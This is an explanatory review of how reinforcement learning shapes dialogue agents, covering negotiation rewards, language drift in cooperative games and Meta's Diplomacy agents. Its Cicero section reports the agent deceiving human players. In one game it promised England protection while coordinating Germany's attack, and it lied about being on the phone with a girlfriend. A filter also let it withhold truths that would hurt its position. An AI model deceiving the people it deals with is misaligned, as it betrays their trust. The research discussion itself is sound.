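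The selfish reward is the agent's own points. The fair reward, adapted from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, is the agent's points minus three-quarters of the gap between the two players' scores. If the agent gets 8 points and its partner gets 2, the fair reward is 3.5, while if both get 6 points, it is 6.

Some agents practised against the imitation model, and others against an agent that had already learned to be selfish or one that had learned to be fair. The partner stayed frozen in every case. If a conversation reached 20 messages, it ended and both sides scored zero points.

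Chawla and colleagues attribute the imitation model's tendency to agree, however bad the terms, to its training data, in which most of the human dialogues end in a deal. In one example, the model accepts a division worth nothing to it. An agent trained against such a partner is unlikely to learn when to concede.

The results cover 583 conversations, each with a different person recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Walk-aways are negotiations that ended without a deal, and they count as zero points except in the last column.

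| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Walk-aways | Agent's points in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% | 6.96 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% | 6.88 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% | 6.54 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% | 6.32 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% | 6.43 |
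| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% | 6.12 |

The agent in the first row was trained with the 2017 RL method. Changing only its reward cut walk-aways from 19 in 96 conversations to 5 in 97. Keeping the selfish reward but practising against a selfish agent cut them to 10 in 103. All six agents were trained on the same human data, but the share of negotiations that ended in a walk-away ranged from about a twentieth for some agents to nearly a quarter for one.

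Chawla and colleagues single out the selfish agent that practised against another selfish agent. It created the most value, a combined 12.09 points for the two players, and its human partners scored higher than those of any other agent. In one conversation it first asks for a book that is worth all 10 points to the person. When the person objects, it settles for the ball and two hats, which gives it 7 points and leaves the person with 10.

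Whether this agent was the best depends on the goal. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly, and a fair agent had the highest average. The fair agents also had fewer walk-aways, and people liked them more and were more satisfied with the outcome. The clearest finding is that a stubborn practice partner made selfish training much less damaging. The agent trained this way scored fewer points per deal than the 2017 recipe (6.54 compared with 6.96) but closed more deals.

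The selfish partner was probably no closer to a typical human negotiator than the imitation model was. It had learned to press a softer opponent, and two such agents could repeat their demands until time ran out. But unlike the imitation model, it would refuse, so the agent training against it learned that refusing to concede could leave it with nothing. In this respect, a partner that had moved further from the human data prepared the agent better for negotiating with people.

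The walk-away rates are hard to compare with those from 2017. In nearly 30% of conversations, the two sides entered different final divisions, which would have counted as failures under the original rules. Chawla and colleagues attributed the mismatches mainly to mistakes by the agent or the person, and corrected the entries by hand where the agreed deal was clear.

### What later language models changed

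Developers now usually start from large language models that have already learned English from other text, so negotiation dialogues no longer have to supply the language. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, kept He and colleagues' separation of strategy from wording. A small planner picks one of 11 bargaining strategies for CraigslistBargain, and a frozen large model puts it into words. Human dialogues are used only for the planner's initial training. During RL, language models play both buyer and seller, and another language model judges the outcome. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, take only the scenarios from existing negotiation datasets and have language models generate all the conversations.

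Other developers have gone back to training wording and strategy together. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers, with no dialogue acts and no human negotiations to imitate. They used a KL penalty, and most of the sellers improved without their prose breaking down. But when the researchers trained the smallest model at ten times the usual learning rate, 53.4% of its messages began with "I appreciate", up from 16.1% before RL. It also improved only against a buyer from the same model family as its practice partners, not against one from another company.

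Pre-training does not rule out worse damage. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models playing a hidden-role game began producing random tokens after a few rounds of training when the KL penalty was too weak.

The simulated partner still matters. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), language models that play customers are wordier and more uniformly polite than real customers, which creates an "easy mode" for the systems they test. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained general-purpose chat assistants that differed only in their simulated user, then had 283 people compare them on writing tasks. The assistant that practised with a language model told to act like a user won 50.6% of comparisons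 with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The one that practised with a model trained on real users' messages won 58.1%.

This seems to conflict with Chawla and colleagues' result, where moving the partner away from the human data helped. The results may differ because of what the data recorded. Suh and colleagues used conversations between people and chatbots, which is also the setting in which people would use the finished assistant. The Deal or No Deal dialogues recorded people bargaining with each other, so they offered little evidence of how a person responds to a program that keeps repeating the same demand.

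## Cooperative games that measure how far language drifts

When RL changes a negotiating model's messages, perplexity cannot show whether the offer itself has changed or only its wording. Researchers can distinguish the two in a cooperative game where they know what each message should convey. For example, if a speaker must convey the content of a French sentence in English, a human translation shows what the English message should mean. Both players also receive the same reward, so neither gains by bluffing or holding out.

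Researchers detect a loss of grammar by scoring the messages with a separate language model trained on human text. They detect a loss of word meaning by comparing each message with a human reference, or by checking whether a program trained on human captions can use the message to find the right picture. They detect word uses that only training partners understand by giving the same messages to the speaker's partner and to people, then comparing how well each understands them.

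### Reward without human language

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two networks without any human language to start from. The answerer sees an object with a colour, a shape and a line style, such as a green dotted square. The questioner has to report two of these attributes, and only it is told which two. They take turns sending one symbol at a time, two each, and the symbols have no preset meaning. Both networks receive an RL reward when the report is correct.

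The networks always learned to score perfectly on the objects they trained with, but their symbols rarely worked like words. When each network had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019), which reuses the game, gives a simple example of such a code, in which "1" means a purple solid square and "2" means a purple solid circle, with no shared symbol for "purple" or "solid". A code like this has no entry for a new object, and the networks got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time on objects held back from training.

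Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for the questioner and four for the answerer, and wiped the answerer's memory between turns. Under these limits, the questioner came to use each symbol to ask for one attribute, and "1" in reply to the colour question always meant blue. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%. The code was now regular, but a person would still need a key to read it, because the reward did not favour the English word "blue" over "1".

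### French to German by way of English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela used two networks, one translating French into English and the other translating that English into German. They first trained each network separately on translated TED talks, so both had already been trained on English before the joint training began. They then trained the networks together on picture captions, using only the French and German versions.

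The French–English network learned through REINFORCE, with a reward equal to the log probability that its partner assigned to the correct German caption. The partner was also learning to translate whatever "English" it received, so the two could change their usage together, as Facebook's negotiators had when both were learning. Because the captions also existed in English, the researchers could score the "English" passed between the networks using BLEU. This score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

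| Joint training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| French–English network frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| RL alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| RL with visual reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| RL with fluency reward (Wikipedia text) | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| RL with fluency reward (captions) | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| RL with both rewards (Wikipedia text) | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| RL with both rewards (captions) | 26.2 | 27.9 |

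RL alone raised the German score by 8 points but lowered the English score by 15. A caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", followed by more repetitions of "table". The partner's German still described an older man, but in a black shirt. In one run, "punk" came to mean "child", a use that appeared in no training text. The network used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", and in the printed examples the partner correctly translated it as "Kind".

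The fluency reward adds a second term to the speaker's reward:

reward = log P(correct German | message) + β × log P(message)

A language model trained on English text supplies P(message), the probability of the message. This term doesn't depend on the French sentence, so it rewards a fluent message equally whether its content is right or wrong. Lee, Cho and Kiela's example is "democracy is a political system" as a possible message when the subject is two elephants and a lion.

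The fluency reward restored much of the grammar but very little of the content. In the table, it recovered 9 of the 15 lost BLEU points with Wikipedia text and 13 with captions, but BLEU counts words like "a" and "the" as well as words like "jacket". On a set of TED talk sentences, the network trained by RL alone reproduced 57% of the determiners (words such as "the") in the human translations, and the fluency reward raised this to 72%. For nouns the figure rose only from 38% to 39%, and for verbs from 17% to 18%. For adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%.

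The visual reward comes from a program trained on human captions to match sentences with pictures. It rewards the speaker when the message fits the picture that the caption describes. With both rewards, the network reproduced 43% of nouns, 26% of verbs and 33% of adjectives, and the researchers found no swapped words like "punk". The matching program did not change during training, so it could not learn a private code from the two translators. This protection works only for messages about visible things, which excludes most of what negotiators say.

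The networks that kept most of their English also produced the best German, so protecting the language cost no reward here.

### Testing the messages on people

Lazaridou and colleagues tested their speakers with human listeners as well as with the listeners they had trained with. The speaker describes one of two clip-art scenes and the listener picks the one described, so guessing is right half the time. The table gives the results for pairs of similar scenes. People judged 400 descriptions from each speaker.

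| Speaker | Success with training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| RL, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Imitation of human captions | 77% | 78% |
| Imitation, then RL | 82% | 62% |
| Imitation, then RL with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Imitation and RL together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen imitation model with reranker | 83% | 86% |

The speaker trained without human language did best with its partner, but people could only guess what it meant. Whenever RL could change the captioning model itself, people understood its descriptions less well than those of a model trained only by imitation, even though the imitation model describes its scene without seeing the other scene.

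The KL penalty preserved fluency much better than it preserved usefulness to people. The average log probability of a message under a separate language model, a measure of fluency, was −8.6 for imitation, −442 after RL without the penalty and −11.8 with it. But people chose correctly 9 percentage points less often after RL with the penalty than they did with imitation.

Only the reranker, which chooses among twenty captions from the frozen model, improved on imitation. The most successful version estimates how likely a listener is to pick the right scene after hearing each caption, then multiplies this by the caption's probability under the captioning model. The comparison somewhat favours the reranker, because it sees both scenes while the captioning model fine-tuned with RL sees only the target.

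Choosing from a frozen model's sentences does not fully prevent words from changing meaning either. Another version of the reranker sometimes picked captions that used "tree" to mean the ground, such as "the tent is in the tree". Selection can make an occasional mistake common, as with the rare lie in the bargaining example.

To rule out such mistakes, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the model's captions with ones that people had written for the target scene, so every message was grammatical and true. When the speaker learned only how to choose among these captions, its partner picked the right scene 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When both networks could also adjust how they processed the images, the partner's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the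 partner picked correctly. The researchers suggest that the sentence had come to stand for something else, such as a yellow hat or a darker image. People's success fell only slightly, but it fell as the partner's rose, as we would expect if the networks were using the sentences in a private way.

Freezing the listener should prevent such pacts. The researchers retrained four of the speakers with a listener that had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed. Success with human listeners rose from 69% to 75% for RL with a KL penalty, and from 86% to 87% for the best reranker, but fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that combined imitation and RL. The fixed listener helped in most cases, but the two speakers whose captioning models RL had changed still fell short of the 78% that plain imitation achieved.

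### When to use the human data

Lowe and colleagues found that human data should come before self-play, and an example shows why. Suppose ten words must name ten shapes, and human examples cover only four of them. A network that learns the examples first can use self-play to match the remaining six words to the remaining six shapes. A network that starts with self-play already has ten arbitrary names. The human examples then correct four of these but leave the other six unchanged, and some of those now clash with the corrected ones. In a small experiment of this kind, the networks that began with self-play ended up using different words for the same thing and could no longer solve the task.

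In a game where the listener picks one picture out of ten from an English description, however, imitating human captions only at the start and then switching to self-play did much worse than schedules that kept returning to the captions. Under those schedules, success with human captions usually fell after each block of self-play and recovered after the next block of imitation. The schedules that kept returning to the captions performed fairly similarly, though freezing the speaker helped slightly. Lowe and colleagues doubt that the exact ranking would hold in other tasks.

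They also trained 50 sets of agents separately and taught a single student to imitate them all. The student understood the human captions better than agents trained in the ordinary way. One likely reason is that a private habit in one set of agents is unlikely to appear in the other 49.

### Seeded iterated learning

Returning to human data works less well when the data are scarce, noisy or about something other than the task. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed a method, seeded iterated learning, that uses human data only to train the initial models. In the translation game, it repeats this cycle:

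1. Copy the current speaker and listener, the "students", to create two "teachers".
2. Train the teachers together on the task for 4,000 steps, with nothing to protect their English.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for the training sentences, and train the student speaker to imitate them for 200 steps.
4. Train the student listener for 300 steps to understand the new student speaker, then return to step 1.

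The idea comes from research on how languages change as one generation learns from another. A learner with limited exposure picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones, so the short imitation stage should pass on the teacher's progress at the task while filtering out many of its odd new usages. In most cycles, the separate language model did give the student's messages a higher probability as English than the teacher's. The teacher's messages are synthetic demonstrations, so human data influence later students only through what each generation has kept of them.

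Lu and colleagues tested this in the French–German game. The last column shows how often an image-matching program could use the English message to find the right picture among twenty.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Task score alone | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Task score plus human data, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
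| Task score plus human data, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

The researchers trained these networks by passing the German translator's errors back through the English message to adjust the speaker directly, instead of using REINFORCE. The English still collapsed when only the task score counted, which suggests that drift comes from the objective rather than a particular RL algorithm.

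Seeded iterated learning kept the English intact and produced the best German, but it beat a well-chosen mixture with human data by less than one BLEU point. In a small trial, 22 people compared pairs of translations and did not clearly favour either method. When the researchers stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training, the English began to deteriorate immediately.

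An appendix to the paper relates these methods to KL divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first:

KL(human ‖ model) = constant − average log P(human messages under the model)

KL(model ‖ human) = −average log P(model's messages under the human model) − entropy of the model

Minimising the first is ordinary imitation, so mixing human data into training penalises a model for becoming unlikely to say things that people say. The KL penalty minimises the second, which rewards fluency, as the 2019 translation experiment did, and also rewards entropy, or randomness.

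Lu and colleagues tried the second version, using a language model trained on English captions as the human model. It did worse than no protection on both the English and the German, mainly because of the randomness bonus. Without the bonus it did better than unprotected training, but the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning. The caption model isn't given the French sentence, so it can only pull messages towards plausible captions in general. With a reference model trained to translate from French, the penalty would also discourage mistranslations. The protection from a KL penalty therefore depends on what information the reference model has about the situation.

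Later that year, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, found a weakness in mixing task training with human data, which had looked very good until then. After about 150,000 training steps, the speaker's English suddenly collapsed, and this happened repeatedly. Giving the human data more weight could delay the collapse but made the German worse. As the English collapsed, the updates from the task and from the human data began to push the speaker's parameters in opposite directions. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the TED talks in the human data and the picture captions in the task, though they say the exact mechanism is unclear.

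Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its speaker came to give real human translations a lower probability. The researchers therefore combined it with the simple mixture, so that the teacher trains on the task score and the human data together, and the student imitates only the teacher. The combined method avoided the collapse and had the highest final English BLEU of the methods they compared, while its German was about as good as the others'. It gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than the simple mixture did.

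### DeepSeek-R1 and mixed languages

Large language models are first trained on far more human text than these small networks, but RL can still change how they write. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by RL without first imitating any worked solutions. Training rewarded it for correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, also describes these problems.

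R1-Zero started from human language, because DeepSeek had pre-trained its base model on web pages and books, mostly in Chinese and English. But no listener had to understand its reasoning, so a readable solution earned no more reward than an unreadable one with the same answer. The training included a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, but with a very small coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty could slow the model's drift but not keep it close to its starting point.

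For the main R1 model, DeepSeek first used thousands of readable synthetic examples, each in a single language. The company took correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more in the same way, and had people check the results. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 at two early stages.

| Test | RL only (R1-Zero) | Examples only | Examples, then RL |
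|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% |

The model trained on the examples followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at mathematics and science. RL then recovered much of the loss in those subjects without undoing the gain in following instructions. These tests do not measure readability, though, and the last column also reflects a language-consistency reward that DeepSeek added during this stage of RL. The reward equals the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language.

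To isolate the effect of that reward, DeepSeek ran a separate experiment on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, training it on the same starting examples and then running RL with and without the language reward. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. The single-language examples had given the model a good start, but it needed the reward to keep to one language during RL. That reward only counts words and, like the fluency reward in the translation game, does not check what they mean.

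## Diplomacy: staying compatible with human players

Partners who train only with each other can develop private habits even without language. In the board game Diplomacy, players cooperate through the orders they give their armies and fleets, and an agent that has practised only against itself may cooperate in ways that people don't recognise. Researchers at Meta worked on this problem for several years. They first built agents for "no-press" Diplomacy, which allows no messages, and then built Cicero, which could also converse with other players.

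In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including another player's. Players need allies to make progress, but only one can win, and nothing forces them to keep promises. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

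### Conventions that more computing power cannot find

When two allies want to capture a province that borders both of them, one has to attack while the other supports, and the support counts only if it names the attacker's exact move. It doesn't matter which of them attacks, but if both attack or both support, the plan fails. A group of players who always settle this the same way share a convention, and a newcomer used to the opposite choice will keep failing to coordinate with them. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) use this kind of coordination to explain why an excellent player in one group can be a poor one in another.

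In a balanced two-player game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can approach a strategy that does not lose on average to anyone, whatever their habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate, even with infinite computing power. There may be many workable conventions, of which people use only a few. More self-play makes an agent better at playing with copies of itself, but those games contain no information about which conventions people use. The paper's clearest example is language, since an agent that learned to talk from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

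### Self-play from scratch and from a human start

The 2021 team tested this with DORA, an agent trained from random weights without any human games. One of its networks estimates how well each player will do from a given position, and another proposes promising orders. On each turn, DORA looks for an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders, meaning a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own, and plays its part. Training adjusts both networks towards the result. DORA also tries small variations on good orders, because a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations.

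The method works well when there is nobody to cooperate with. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% against top human players after an adjustment for luck. In the seven-player tests, one agent played against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that plans with networks trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
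| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-initialised agent | 0.5% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA dominated SearchBot when playing among its own copies but scored below average when all the other players were copies of SearchBot. The strongest evidence that conventions are responsible is that agents from two DORA runs, trained by the same method with different random seeds, each did badly among copies of the other. So DORA's difficulty was not specific to human habits.

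The human-initialised agent was trained similarly, but its networks had first learned to imitate human games. It beat SearchBot easily, so the starting point clearly influenced which conventions it learned. However, the researchers got their best results only when they kept using the original human-trained network to propose orders in the training games and stopped training early. This suggests that the human start was not enough on its own to keep the agent compatible with human players.

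### Planning near the human model

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept the imitation model involved every time the agent chose a move. Their planner, piKL, assumes that each player tries to maximise

expected score − λ × KL(player's policy ‖ human model)

A policy is the probability a player gives each available order, and the human model is an imitation model trained on human games. The weight λ plays the same role as β in the KL-penalised training described earlier, and the solution has the same form. But a player's expected score now depends on what the other six do, so piKL starts with a guess about everyone's orders, calculates how each player would respond under the penalty, averages the responses into the guess and repeats.

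Lowering λ shifts the planner from copying people to pursuing the score. Suppose people choose a bold order only 10% of the time, although it would raise the expected score by 5 percentage points over their usual order. The planner chooses it about 15% of the time with λ at 0.1, and 94% of the time with λ at 0.01.

Shifting a model slightly from imitation towards reward can make it play more like people. In games that demand planning, imitation models play worse than the people they copy because they do not look ahead as people do. In chess, Jacob and colleagues used a related search method to raise a model's accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human orders as well as imitation did and played much better.

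In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues extended the planner to create DiL-piKL, which replaces the single λ with a range of values, as if some players stuck closely to human habits and others cared mostly about winning. They then used DiL-piKL in self-play in place of DORA's equilibrium calculation, keeping the human model fixed as the anchor throughout training. They named the resulting agents Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, after the lower and higher λ settings used in training.

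During a game, both agents assume that players have λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn they choose their own orders with λ at 0.0001. At that setting, an extra tenth of a percentage point of expected score makes an order about 22,000 times as likely as an alternative that people choose equally often. The penalty therefore has little direct effect on the agents' final choice of orders. It keeps them compatible with people mainly by shaping what they expect from others and the networks that propose orders and evaluate positions.

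### How the human start wore off

The 2022 team also trained DNVI to test whether starting from human play was enough. DNVI is like DORA, but its networks begin as imitation models, and it had neither a penalty nor frozen proposals. During training, the researchers tracked each agent's score against six copies of a human-like bot. They also tracked how often its top-ranked orders matched the human choice in about 630 games held back from training. DNVI and DORA both diverged from human play during training, while Diplodocus-High improved its score considerably and continued to predict human orders well.

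The table shows average scores in a mixed population of agents and in a later tournament with people. BRBot trained against pure imitation models, with no penalty on its own play.

| Agent | Use of human data | Score among agents | Score among people | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |
| DNVI | Starting weights | 15% | – | – |
| DNVI with human proposals in training games | Starting weights and proposed orders | 20% | – | – |
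| BRBot | Imitation models as opponents | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout | 28% | 27% | 1 |

DNVI, which started from human weights, scored only 2 points higher than DORA, with a standard error of 1 point on each score. Keeping the human proposals in the training games added another 5 points, and anchoring the planning throughout raised the score to almost 30%. The comparison may overstate Diplodocus's advantage, because five of the eight agents in the test population also planned with DiL-piKL. DNVI never played against people, so the evidence that it had become less compatible with them comes from recorded games and human-like bots.

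### The 200-game tournament

The tournament had 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six people and one agent, and each of four agents played 50 games. The people knew that an AI was playing but not which power it controlled. Among the 43 people and agents who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third on Elo, a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

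Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The highest-ranked person scored 25% over 13 games, while Diplodocus-High scored 27%. DORA had beaten top players in the two-player game, but when it needed human allies it scored 13%, which was clearly worse than Diplodocus and about what an average player would score.

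BRBot practised against imitation models, as Facebook's 2017 agents had. Bakhtin and colleagues think this makes an agent rely too much on the imitator's mistakes, since people are less likely than the imitator to make very bad moves. Diplodocus practised with simulated players that are still human-like but also try to win.

Three expert players also judged games without knowing which agent had played them. Each chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They did not agree on which, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" while another called it "exceptional". They agreed more about DORA. One said it did not seem to account for human vindictiveness, and another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it.

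### Cicero: imitated messages, optimised plans

In the full game, players can negotiate privately before they give their orders. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero learned to do this. Like He and colleagues' price bargainer, Cicero has one component that decides what to do and another that writes the messages.

Cicero's dialogue model began as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, pre-trained on text from the internet. The researchers then trained it to imitate 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games on the website webDiplomacy. Reinforcement learning did not update the dialogue model, so it never learned from experience which phrases won more games.

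To let the planner control the messages, the team labelled each human message with an "intent", the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. Because players lie and change their minds, the orders they actually gave were unreliable labels, so the team used another model to predict the intents. They trained it only on situations in which an automatic lie detector classified the player as truthful. A false promise of support would therefore tend to be labelled "support", even if the sender went on to attack. This taught the dialogue model to connect a promise with the action it described.

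In a game, the planner gives the dialogue model the orders Cicero plans to play that turn, and the model writes a message to match. Plain imitation of the same messages would also have copied the players' lies, which are common in Diplomacy. Any honesty in Cicero's messages about its current orders came from how the researchers labelled the data and from their decision to give the model the real plan.

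Experts rated messages for 126 game situations. When the imitation model had no information about the board or Cicero's plan, 76% of its messages were consistent with the plan. Adding the board raised this to 83%, and adding the plan raised it to 93%. Perplexity changed much less, from 8.02 to 7.94 to 7.70, so it was a poor measure of how much better the messages matched the plan.

Cicero chose its plans by optimisation. A version of piKL predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversation, and Cicero looks for the orders that score best against those predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what a person would do after the same conversation. When it proposes orders to another player, it selects the ones best for itself from those the player might accept. It learned to estimate how good a position is from self-play without messages, since simulating conversations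 would have taken too much computation. A fixed model of human play kept that self-play close to human behaviour throughout.

Cicero then checks each candidate message with several filters:

- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, having learned to tell human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones. In a test on 362 examples, they caught 83% of the nonsensical messages.
- An intent filter removes messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. It caught 65% of the messages it should have caught in a test, so about a third still got through.
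- A value filter removes messages that would lower the expected score of the plan, such as one that warns a player of an attack. Experts preferred the messages it accepted to those it rejected 62% of the time.

Other filters screen for toxic language, repetition and irrelevant remarks. The value filter lets expected reward affect what Cicero says. It makes Cicero less likely to reveal truths that would damage its position, and withholding them can mislead an opponent even when Cicero says nothing false.

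### League results and the value of talking

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, it came second. The site warned users that some of its games might include AI agents, but the researchers did not tell opponents that they were facing one. No player suggested in messages during play that they had noticed, though one voiced a suspicion afterwards.

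These results do not show how much Cicero's conversation contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three could send messages and four could not. Messages restricted to game actions helped most, adding about 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages might matter more to people than to copies of Cicero, but the experiment suggests that much of Cicero's strength came from planning.

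### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

The Cicero team described the model as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team and first author of the 2017 Facebook study, went further and said it would "never intentionally backstab". In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute both claims using transcripts of Cicero's games.

In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another case, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. It also lied about itself. When a player asked where it had been after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero replied it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

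Cicero's design suggests that these incidents had different causes. Cicero recalculates its plan after every message it sends or receives, so a promise that fits the plan when it is made can conflict with it by the end of the turn. The planner supplies orders only for the current turn, while the intended orders for later turns come from a model of human play, so a promise about how Cicero would respond to an invasion may not have depended on anything it planned to do. The remark about the girlfriend had nothing to do with orders, so the intents could not make it truthful. The dialogue model had learned from messages written by people, who can naturally give being on the phone as an excuse.

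Park and colleagues' examples show that the safeguards failed, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues report some rates from 24 games between Cicero and people, of which Cicero won 20. The players knew they would face a bot, and they marked each message they received as truthful or a lie. The researchers also used a program to detect broken commitments, where the sender did not give an order they had promised, and successful persuasion, where a player adopted a suggested order they had not planned.

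| Measure | Cicero to people | People to people | People to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% | – |
| Messages with a detected broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but the program found that Cicero broke commitments half as often as they did. Players' suspicions were unreliable, since they correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages from other people. They may also have distrusted messages they thought came from a bot, as by the end of the games they could usually identify Cicero, even on their first encounter with it.

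The lower rate of broken commitments is uncertain too. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it could not detect a broken alliance or a deception that developed over a long conversation, which are the kinds of deception Park and colleagues describe. The two studies are therefore compatible, since Cicero may have been more reliable than people about its next orders and still have been an untrustworthy ally. "Largely honest" is defensible for those orders, but the North Sea transcript is hard to reconcile with "never intentionally backstab".

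Cicero also had less influence over people than they had over each other. Its designers acknowledge that it did not account for how a message might affect relationships later in the game. People admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero (273 lies) and 2% of their messages to other people (45 lies). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

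### Negotiation tactics in newer language models

Newer language models can negotiate in Diplomacy without special training, though not quite as people do. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, December 2025) compared models with people using 1,000 negotiation phases from human games. Three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters each replied to the last message in a phase. Another language model checked the replies for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, sharing personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring.

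The researchers counted how often each tactic appeared per sentence and compared these rates with those in human messages. Magistral, the largest model, was closest to people. A Llama model trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from them, and differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance less often than people did. They also lacked much of the humour, teasing and uncertainty in the human messages, such as one player's remark, "as long as they die, I'm content".

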